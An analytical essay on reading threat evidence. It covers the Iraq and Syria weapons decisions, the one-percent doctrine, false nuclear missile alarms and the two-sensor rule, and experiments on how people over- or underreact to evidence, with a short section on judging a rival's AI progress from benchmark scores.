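George W. Bush's administration twice had to decide whether to attack a country over weapons it might be developing. In March 2003 it invaded Iraq, which turned out to have no nuclear weapons programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. In 2007 it had much better evidence but declined to bomb a building in Syria that turned out to be a nearly finished reactor, well suited to making plutonium for bombs.

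### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked the intelligence agencies for a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later inquiry, the agencies had never produced one on that subject, and their last thorough assessment was from December 2000. They finished the estimate in about three weeks, and Congress authorised the use of force ten days later.

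The U.S. intelligence community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its nuclear programme. Analysts had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They thought it could build one within a year if it bought the nuclear material abroad.

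| Claim | Dissent in the estimate | What UN inspectors had reported by 7 March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau | The tubes were probably for rockets |
| Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa | State's bureau: "highly dubious" | Documents about a deal with Niger were forged |
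| Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons | None | No sign of them |
| Iraq probably had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents | None | No stocks, but a few empty warheads and large gaps in Iraq's records |
| Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents | Air force intelligence | Still under investigation |

The tubes were the main physical evidence of a nuclear programme. The Energy Department, whose experts knew most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were poorly suited to them. State's bureau thought they were probably for artillery rockets, because Iraq wanted so many and made little effort to hide the purchases. But the Energy Department agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, so only State's bureau rejected the main nuclear judgement. The case would have looked much stronger to a policymaker who counted agencies than to one who asked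 which agency knew about centrifuges.

The public version was worded more confidently. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (October 2002), began "Iraq has continued". Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks every passage that the CIA left out. The public paper said that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not name their agencies.

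### What more inspections could have shown

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. One team, under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and made 731 inspections at 411 sites. A second team, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), looked for a nuclear programme. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived one. Blix's team was supervising the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Blix said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

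Inspectors could not prove that Iraq had no hidden weapons, but finding nothing could be much stronger evidence against some kinds of weapons than others. To use invented figures, suppose an official was 90% sure that Iraq had chemical weapons and 70% sure that it had a nuclear programme. Suppose also that, if both existed, three months of inspections would have a 50% chance of finding the chemical weapons and an 80% chance of finding the nuclear programme. The second chance is higher because enrichment needs large plants and leaves detectable traces.

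| | Before inspections | After three months with no finds | After six months with no finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 90% | 82% | 69% |
| Nuclear programme | 70% | 32% | 9% |

After three more months, a confident official would therefore still have believed that Iraq had chemical weapons. But the official would have nearly ruled out the nuclear danger, which was the most alarming part of the case for war.

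A delay of that length had drawbacks. Bush had sent a large army to Kuwait and could not keep it there indefinitely, the summer heat would have made fighting harder, and Iraq was cooperating largely because the army was there. In September 2002 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that occupying Iraq would cost $1 billion to $4 billion a month. If keeping the army waiting had also cost $4 billion a month, three months would have cost $12 billion. Bush's economic adviser Lawrence Lindsey had guessed that a war would cost $100 billion to $200 billion. Counting money alone, waiting was worthwhile if its chance of making the war unnecessary was above 12% for a $100 billion war, or 6% for a $200 billion war.

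The danger of waiting was also small, because the agencies themselves estimated that Iraq would need several years to build a bomb unless it could buy the fissile material. Defenders of the invasion reply that inspections could not go on for ever, and that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, would have rebuilt his weapons programmes once the pressure eased. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that he hoped to do so after sanctions ended. That is a good argument for long-term monitoring, but not for invading in March instead of June.

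### Errors of collection, analysis and decision

In 2005 a presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements, as the Arms Control Association reported. Some of the errors came from how the agencies collected evidence. They had few sources in Iraq after inspectors left in 1998. Their claims about mobile biological factories depended mainly on one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story. American military intelligence passed on his reports without trying to check whether he was reliable.

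Analytical errors made this thin evidence look stronger. According to RFE/RL (2005), the commission found that analysts had assumed Saddam was still pursuing these weapons when they interpreted the little evidence they had. In the estimate, they attributed gaps in the evidence to Iraqi "denial and deception" and noted that Iraq had hidden a great deal before the Gulf War of 1991. Having missed this earlier, they had reason to suspect concealment, but they took the lesson too far. If analysts treat both finding weapons and finding nothing as evidence that Iraq has them, no search can change their minds, and its value of information is zero.

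The commission also found that analysts had misread some satellite pictures. They thought Iraq was moving more chemical weapons because they saw more suspicious trucks at suspected sites. But American satellites had started photographing those sites more often, which could have produced the increase in sightings.

The American inquiries covered the decision less thoroughly. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the commission as saying it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments". The commission found no sign that analysts had distorted evidence under political pressure. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that, without examining the White House, nobody could tell whether leaders should push analysts harder or had already pushed them too hard. In 2008 the Senate committee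 found that intelligence had supported many of the administration's public statements about weapons, but that officials had often left out the disagreements. It found that intelligence had not supported their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners.

Lord Butler's review in 2004 found that the British government's public dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry reported in 2016 that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. It also found that neither intelligence officials nor ministers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

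The decision to invade in March 2003 was an overreaction to the evidence about weapons, even judged by what was known at the time. The agencies gave Bush bad estimates, and he was entitled to take their high confidence seriously. But by 7 March inspectors had undermined the main evidence for a nuclear programme, and he did not ask the agencies for a new estimate. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of British foreign intelligence, had reported after a visit to Washington in July 2002 that officials there saw war as inevitable. If he was right, nothing the inspectors found was likely to change the decision.

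### What the war cost

The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2023 that the United States had spent about $1.79 trillion on the wars in Iraq and Syria since 2003. Care for veterans until 2050 would raise this to $2.89 trillion. The project also estimated that the violence in Iraq had directly killed about 280,000 to 315,000 people, most of them civilians. About 4,500 American and 179 British military personnel also died. These totals include the later war against Islamic State, which might have happened in some form without the invasion. But even a fraction of the spending would be many times the cost of three more months of inspections.

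### The building in the Syrian desert

By 2001, American intelligence had noticed contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists. In 2005 it learned of a joint project somewhere in eastern Syria, then searched satellite pictures and found a large, plain building near the Euphrates. The exterior was already complete and gave no clue to the building's purpose.

In spring 2007 Israel gave Washington dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. Analysts confirmed that the photographs were of the right building by matching windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite pictures, according to the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The interior closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which had made plutonium for that country's bombs. The Syrian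 building had no power lines or equipment for supplying electricity, and Syria had added false walls and a roof to hide its shape.

Analysts gave Bush four conclusions, with different levels of confidence:

| Conclusion | Confidence before the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium |
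| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low |

The officials believed that the reactor was for weapons and could think of no other use for it. They still called their confidence low because they had no direct evidence of the other parts of a weapons programme. They had found no work on a bomb design and no plant for reprocessing, the chemical step that extracts plutonium from used fuel. "Low confidence" described how much evidence they had, not how likely they thought the conclusion was.

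### Why Bush declined and Israel struck

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush wrote in his memoir that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies told him it had a weapons programme. Vice President Dick Cheney argued for an American strike, but by his own account nobody else in the meeting supported him. Bush preferred to use diplomacy, backed by the threat of force, to get Syria to dismantle or permanently disable the reactor. According to Arab News, Bush also wrote in the memoir that Israel attacked after failing to persuade his administration to do so.

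Israel had less time to act and faced a greater threat. American officials thought Syria might start the reactor within weeks or months, and after that a strike could have spread radioactive material. Bush's plan would also have revealed to Syria that others knew about the reactor, giving it a reason to start early. Israeli leaders considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to their country's existence. Israeli planes destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

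The two governments could have agreed on the evidence and still made different choices. In the invented example, a miss causes a loss of 60 and the switching point is 2/7. If a miss causes a loss of only 20 for a government further from the danger, its switching point rises to 2/3. At a probability of one half, the first government should act and the second should not.

Israel also made retaliation less likely by staying silent, which allowed Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to deny that he had lost a reactor. The United States waited until April 2008 to publish the evidence because it feared that earlier disclosure would push him into a wider war.

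### When a false alarm raises the standard of proof

A decision-maker who has acted on a false alarm has good reason to be more careful next time. The next mistake may do more harm, because allies and the public will have less patience for it. If the loss from acting needlessly in the invented example doubles from 20 to 40, the switching point rises from 0.29 to 0.44. Bush had reason to be more careful in 2007, because a second attack on an Arab country over weapons that didn't exist would have severely damaged American credibility.

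The evidence about Syria deserved more weight than the evidence about Iraq. In Iraq, analysts had depended on an unreliable defector, Curveball, and on guesses about the purpose of ordinary equipment. In Syria, they had photographs of a reactor and had checked them against independent pictures. The failure in Iraq was a reason to check who had taken the photographs, but not to distrust all intelligence equally.

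Officials can also apply a higher standard of evidence to the wrong question. Bush wanted his agencies to say that Syria had a weapons programme, and for that they needed evidence of reprocessing or bomb design. A country usually needs these only after its reactor has made some plutonium, so the evidence may not appear until the programme is harder to stop. The more useful question in the summer of 2007 was whether Syria could be allowed to start a secret reactor with no plausible civilian purpose. The agencies could already answer most of that with high confidence.

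Still, Bush's caution did not clearly lead to the wrong decision. He had a plan to stop the reactor without a war, but Israel bombed the reactor before the plan could be tested. The American briefers had learned from Iraq too. They separated evidence from assessment and told the president how well supported each conclusion was, which the public paper on Iraq had not done.

### What the nuclear inspectors concluded

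Syria demolished the ruins, buried them, and obstructed the IAEA for years. ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, said in 2011 that the case "should have been reported to the IAEA" instead of being settled by force. The IAEA (2012) repeated its 2011 conclusion that the building was "very likely" a reactor, but said it could not assess three other suspected sites.

The agency got proper access only after Assad fell in late 2024. ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026) describes the agency's confidential report of September 2026. Inspectors had excavated cooling equipment consistent with a reactor and verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a site the new government had disclosed. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* adds that 55 tonnes of this was in fuel rods, roughly one full load for a reactor the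 size of the one at Yongbyon.

These findings filled two gaps that reporters had pressed American officials about in 2008. Syria had made the fuel itself, and the IAEA linked one of the other sites to "planned reprocessing activities". That makes the low-confidence judgement look correct. In Murphy (2026), *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, however, Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, calls the reactor "very efficient" at making material for weapons but says that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged".

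Getting this evidence took 19 years and a change of government. Amano's alternative might have worked faster while the building was still standing, since Syria would have struggled to hide a reactor from inspectors at the site. But the inspectors would have needed Assad's permission to enter, and the reactor was weeks or months from starting.

### Whether preventive strikes delay programmes

Israel had bombed an Arab reactor before. In June 1981 its planes destroyed Osirak, which France was building near Baghdad for research. Many people treat that attack as proof that preventive strikes work. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera* argues that without it, American forces might have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq in 1991. Ford, a US Air Force officer who interviewed Israeli policymakers, also views the attack favourably and argues that such strikes buy time.

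Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded instead that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the attack on the Osirak reactor, and that the attack led it to start one in secret. Losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but a decade later it was close to being able to build a weapon. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Osirak was meant to teach Iraqi scientists skills they could later use in a better reactor, not to make plutonium for bombs.

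A strike can therefore slow a programme down and still make a bomb more likely. Suppose that without a strike a country has a 20% chance of seriously trying to build a bomb, and a 60% chance of succeeding within ten years if it tries. Its overall chance of building a bomb in that time is 12%. If a strike reduces the chance of success to 40% but raises the chance of trying to 80%, the overall chance rises to 32%.

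In August 1981, State Department analysts judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in weapons, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021). Supporters of the strike can answer that Saddam might have sought a bomb anyway, and that a working reactor would have given him an easier start. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the Iraqi records can show only what he had decided by 1981.

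Across 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, peacetime strikes caused modest delays, and wartime raids did less, often because they missed or the attackers did not know where to aim. Strikes worked best when the target country was still far from having a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer suggests this is because a country with little nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that can already make its own nuclear material can recover quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Syria is closer to the first type, since it depended on North Korean help, and there is no public evidence that it tried to rebuild. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult anyway.

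Strikes can also make a weapons programme harder to monitor. Iraq continued its programme in secret after the 1981 strike, and its progress shocked inspectors in 1991. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. More than a year later, Grossi said that the IAEA had no access to the damaged sites and had lost track of the uranium there, according to Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'daki nükleer tesislerin durumu hakkında bilgi sahibi olmadıklarını söyledi*. In models of preventive war, hidden progress is a cause of mistaken attacks, but here an attack made progress harder to see. A government that strikes may face the same decision again a few years later with worse evidence.

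### Treating one percent as a certainty

In November 2001 Cheney learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. The journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Cheney responded with the rule that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had "to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

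Part of this is sound. A 1% chance of a disaster can justify an expensive response if the disaster is bad enough. Suppose the loss from a miss in the invented example is 5,000 instead of 60. The switching point falls to 0.4%, so acting now is better than never acting even at a probability of 1%. But the same test as before, which catches 90% of real threats and gives a false alarm 20% of the time, is better still:

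- Never act: 0.01 × 5,000 = 50
- Act now: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 20 = 19.9
- Test first: 0.009 × 10 + 0.001 × 5,000 + 0.198 × 20 = 9.05

The test is worth about 10.9, more than half the expected loss from acting now. An alarm raises the probability that the threat is real to about 4%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.1%, which is below the switching point. Suppose each week of delay adds 100 to the loss from acting late if the threat is real. The expected loss then rises by only 0.009 × 100 = 0.9 a week, so waiting up to 12 weeks for the test is worthwhile.

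An official who replaces the 1% with certainty gets a different answer. The expected loss appears to be 10 from acting now and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 509 from testing first. The official has already assumed that the threat is real, so a test can change the decision only by missing it. Testing therefore seems to have no value, however good the test and however small the real danger. The rule also gives no way to choose between threats. A government with fifty separate reports, each with a 1% chance of being true, would have to respond fully to all fifty, though the expected number of true reports is only 0.5.

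It is unclear how much this rule influenced the invasion of Iraq, since the agencies told Bush that the weapons almost certainly existed and he did not need an argument for acting on a 1% chance. He did not follow the rule in Syria, where the chance of a weapons programme was far above 1%.

In Pakistan, the government responded to the 1% chance mostly by investigating. CIA director George Tenet flew to Islamabad to press for answers, and Pakistan detained and questioned the scientists, who had discussed nuclear weapons with bin Laden. Investigators found no sign that the scientists had given him the means to build one.

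## False missile warnings and the two-sensor rule

Like Cheney's rule, the American rules for responding to a missile warning are fixed in advance, but they require a test, which his rule left no room for. According to the Jamestown Foundation, two sources of information must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike. The sources have to work on different physical principles, so officers call the rule "dual phenomenology". They have little time to apply it, because a land-based missile arrives in about 30 minutes and one from a submarine can arrive much sooner.

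### Sensors and conferences

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the system worked at the time. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. Other heat sources can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but a radar will find no missile there. Radars are prone to different errors. On 3 October 1979, one misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, got the call at four in the morning and said afterwards that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

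The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they often raised alarms over nothing. Officers dealt with these alarms in up to three stages:

| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at four command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, who could also order steps to protect the forces | 4 |
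| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | 0 |

### What independence is worth

In 1979, officers held 78 of the 147 conferences about possible threats. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 78 were false alarms from satellites, and that radars would wrongly confirm one false alarm in 1,000. If the satellites and radars make mistakes for unrelated reasons, they would both be wrong at the same time 78 × 0.001 = 0.078 times a year, or about once in 13 years.

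Now suppose a share *s* of the satellites' false alarms has a cause that also makes the radars falsely show an attack, such as a fault in a computer that handles both sets of data. The number of false alarms that pass both checks each year is then 78 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.001).

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False alarms that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.078 a year |
| 1% | 0.86 a year |
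| 10% | 7.9 a year |
| All | 78 a year |

If a common cause produces just 1% of false alarms, double false alarms are 11 times as frequent as they would be without it. Making the radars ten times more reliable would reduce double false alarms only from 0.86 to 0.79, while removing the common cause would reduce them to 0.078.

Even agreement between two independent sensors does not prove that an attack is under way. If a real attack came once a century and both sensors always detected it, a satellite alarm alone would have about a 1 in 7,800 chance of being real. If radar confirmed the alarm, the chance would rise to about 11%. That is still a poor basis for launching nuclear weapons, so confirmation by two sensors can only be a minimum requirement. The rule also misses more real attacks. If each type of sensor independently misses 1% of them, requiring both to agree raises that to about 2%.

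### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that runs the warning system, showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The attack was a simulation meant for testing that had got into a NORAD computer system. The same attack appeared at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup command post, because all four command posts were showing the output of that one system. Their agreement meant that the alarm did not look like a local fault (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure (National Security Archive 2012, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*).

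Officers could check the screens because they also received some data directly from the sensors. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the check to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed signs that the attack wasn't real. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

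In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told American diplomats at NATO that the fighters carried no nuclear weapons and turned back within minutes. Wright adds that bomber crews went to their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Brown had a reason to play the incident down, but he was writing less than two weeks after it and had access to the commanders.

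Carter wrote on Brown's memorandum that the alarm "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it soon reached 200. Officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Even so, in less than two minutes Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to their planes to start the engines.

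According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first alarm. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. The command posts had different numbers, and the satellites and radars detected nothing at any point. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Brown told Carter that officers had recognised the data as false within two or three minutes.

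It still took 32 minutes to close the incident. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the Pacific Command's airborne command post had orders to prepare for take-off whenever such a conference met, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Because the procedure tied this precaution to the meeting instead of to the evidence, a conference meant to calm things down led to another plane taking off.

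The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its officers could not see the altered numbers.

NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and on 6 June the equipment produced another false attack warning. A software change meant to catch the error failed, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The alert lasted 17 minutes. Afterwards NORAD changed the test messages so they no longer looked like warnings and installed a screen that showed what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors, under most conditions, before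 alerting the crews.

### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Tension was high, partly because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more.

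Petrov doubted the warning because he had trained for an all-out attack, not one with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system, according to WGBH (2017). He reported it to his superiors as a false alarm, although he could not yet be sure. The ground radars should have picked up the missiles minutes later but showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. He could relax only after about 23 minutes, when the missiles should have landed. The satellite system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

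The last four warnings should not have worried Petrov much more than the first, because they came from the same satellite system reacting to the same sunlight. But his argument that five missiles were too few for a real attack was weaker than the radar check. It relied on a guess about American plans, and it could have led him to dismiss a small strike on the Soviet leadership.

Chatham House describes a danger that was serious but smaller than the nuclear war many accounts credit Petrov with preventing. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors might have issued a preliminary command, readying the chain of command to carry out a launch order. Soviet leaders would still have had to give that order, and the radars would probably have shown them there were no missiles. Still, it was much safer that they never had to decide in such a tense month.

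### Precautions on weak evidence

The American system required very little evidence for a precaution and a great deal for a launch. Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because planes on the ground had only minutes to escape and the crews could switch the engines off again. In his note to Carter, Brown pointed out that the United States had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air all the time in the 1950s and 1960s. Better warning had allowed it to replace these constant flights with a brief precaution after each alarm.

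The same reasoning explains why American commanders accept more false alarms about short-range missiles, since troops who take shelter for nothing lose only a few minutes. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 military instruction that requires warning of a nuclear attack on the United States to be "unambiguous". For missiles aimed at troops abroad, the instruction puts speed first, despite "the increased likelihood of false event reports".

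A precaution that is easy to reverse can still alarm a rival. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and go on alert in response. An unnamed official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

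People who studied these alarms disagreed about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since nobody came near to ordering a launch, but false data led planes to take off and crews to start their engines. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor, argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. A missile test is a particular problem for the two-sensor rule because both sensors would correctly detect a real missile. In March 1980 one of four Soviet training missiles seemed at first to be on a path that might reach North America. Officers needed another five minutes to work out that it would land in the Soviet Union.

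Wright argues that the United States should give up the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning alone. He wrote in 2015 that even if an attack destroyed all 450 of them, submarines could still retaliate with about 1,050 warheads. His argument is strong because the submarines make it much less dangerous to wait for proof.

### Where the rule stops working

The rule also works only if the second sensor reports in time. The Mitchell Institute (2022) warns that China and Russia are fielding low-flying hypersonic missiles that American ground radars cannot track early enough to give warning. Officials would have to act on satellite data alone, wait until it was too late, or build another kind of sensor.

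A rival's progress in AI is much harder to judge than a missile launch. The satellites compared each flash with the known heat patterns of Soviet missiles, and officers held about seven conferences a day to assess the sensor readings. They learned within half an hour whether an alarm was real. Governments see only a few surprising AI models a year, nobody knows what a dangerous advance will look like, and finding out whether an alarm was justified can take months. Officials therefore have no good way to estimate how often their evidence misleads them.

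Public benchmarks also make it easy to count the same evidence several times. In the invented example, the decision-maker starts with a 0.3 probability that the rival is close. Suppose the rival's model scores high on five public benchmarks, and each high score is twice as likely if the rival is close than if it isn't. If the five scores are independent, the probability rises to 93%. But if the developer trained the model on leaked questions from all five, or tuned it for tests of that kind, the scores may amount to only one piece of evidence. If they do, the probability rises only to 46%.

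The government test in the example is well worth running at 46% but seems worthless at 93%, so an official who counts the benchmarks as five separate confirmations would skip the test that could expose the mistake.

Private test questions, like some that government testers used on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, remove leaked questions as a shared cause of error. They do not help if the model is good at tests in general but poor at real work. Other kinds of evidence would include long trials on practical tasks, records of the rival's chip purchases and electricity use, and reports from its paying customers. A government that wants a two-sensor rule for AI would have to decide in advance which of these count as separate sources, because after a surprise officials will be tempted to count whatever supports the response they already prefer.

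## Experiments and simulation games on reacting to surprising news

Officials who count each piece of evidence only once can still give it too much or too little weight. Studies seem to conflict on which mistake is more common. In *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, Bastianello and Imas (2025) report that surveys of economic and financial forecasts mostly find overreaction to news, while laboratory experiments on judging probabilities mostly find underreaction. Two sets of experiments explain much of the difference by showing that people respond too little to the quality of evidence, so they overrate poor evidence and underrate good evidence.

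### Noticing that the world has changed

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) reports three experiments on telling a real change from noise, and introduces them with two business cases. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to an X-ray manufacturing method. It took this as a fundamental shift in the technology and committed significant resources to the method, but the shift never came. The bicycle maker Schwinn made the opposite mistake when it dismissed mountain bikes as a fad.

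In the first experiment, a computer drew balls from a bin of mostly red ones. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones without telling the 40 participants. Participants knew the mix of colours in both bins and the chance of a switch. After each of ten draws, they estimated the probability that the computer had switched. The main colour made up 60%, 75% or 90% of its bin, and the chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, which gave 12 conditions.

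If the first ball is blue, the probability that the computer has switched varies widely across these conditions. It is only 3% with 60% bins and a 2% chance of a switch, but 69% with 90% bins and a 20% chance. Participants adjusted for such differences, but not nearly enough. Massey and Wu call this "system neglect", because people attend to the signal and neglect the system that produced it. They predicted that people would be most prone to overreact when signals are noisy and change is rare, and most prone to underreact when signals are precise and change is common.

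The first experiment only partly supports this, because participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. In the most precise and changeable condition, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimates by 23 percentage points, but it raised them by 12. In the noisiest and most stable condition, it should have raised them by 6 points but raised them by 2. Participants fell short by more points in the first of these conditions, as Massey and Wu predicted, but by a larger share of the correct change in the second.

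The other two experiments also showed clear overreaction. In the second, Massey and Wu chose sequences whose right answer was always about 40%, 50% or 60%. The 32 participants tended to answer too high when the balls were noisy and switches were rare, and too low when the balls were precise and switches were common.

In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct answer. In the noisiest and most stable condition, they first bet on blue when the true probability of a switch averaged 11%, but in the most precise and changeable condition they waited until it averaged 90%. The 90% figure overstates their delay. A blue ball on the first draw in that condition raises the chance that the next one comes from the blue bin from 20% to 75%, so even a perfect predictor would usually switch at a probability well above 50%.

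Students in the third experiment changed their predictions 42% more often than a perfect predictor would have, although participants in the first had generally revised their estimates too little. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give estimates can adjust their last answer in small steps, while people who have to choose can only keep their answer or switch. Many policy decisions are closer to the third experiment, because an official whose estimate has barely changed may still have to decide whether to stop a chip shipment.

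### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, focused on the strength of the evidence. They showed 500 online participants a card from one of two decks and asked how likely the card was to have come from each. In the main version, the share of spades in one deck equalled the share of diamonds in the other. If that share was 52%, a spade meant a 52% chance that the card came from the deck with more spades.

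Participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They overreacted when the share was below 60% and underreacted when it was above about 67%. Earlier experiments of this kind had not tested draws of one card or ball with a share below 60%, which helps explain why they mostly found underreaction.

The results fit the formula 0.88 × *S*^0.76 for the perceived strength of evidence. *S* is the true strength, measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Perceived and true strength are equal when the ratio is about 1.8. On average, people overreact to weaker evidence and underreact to stronger evidence.

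The table applies this formula to the invented example, where the decision-maker should act if the probability that the rival is close exceeds 2/7 (0.286).

| Starting probability that the rival is close | New evidence | Correct new probability | New probability by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A good public score, 1.15 times as likely if the rival is close | 0.277 | 0.289 |
| 0.70 | No alarm from the government test, which is 8 times as likely if the rival is behind | 0.226 | 0.335 |

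In both cases the decision-maker should hold off but acts. The first mistake is an overreaction to weak evidence, and it adds only about 0.6 to the expected loss because the choice was close. The second is an underreaction to good news, though to an outsider it would look like an overreaction to a threat. It adds about 4.2 to the expected loss and makes the test worthless, since this decision-maker would have acted whatever the result.

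To study a more realistic case than drawing cards, Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. A basket early in the game is weak evidence of who will win, while one near the end is strong evidence. The fans gave events in the first quarter about 1.6 times the weight that past games justified, and events in the last quarter less than two-thirds of the justified weight.

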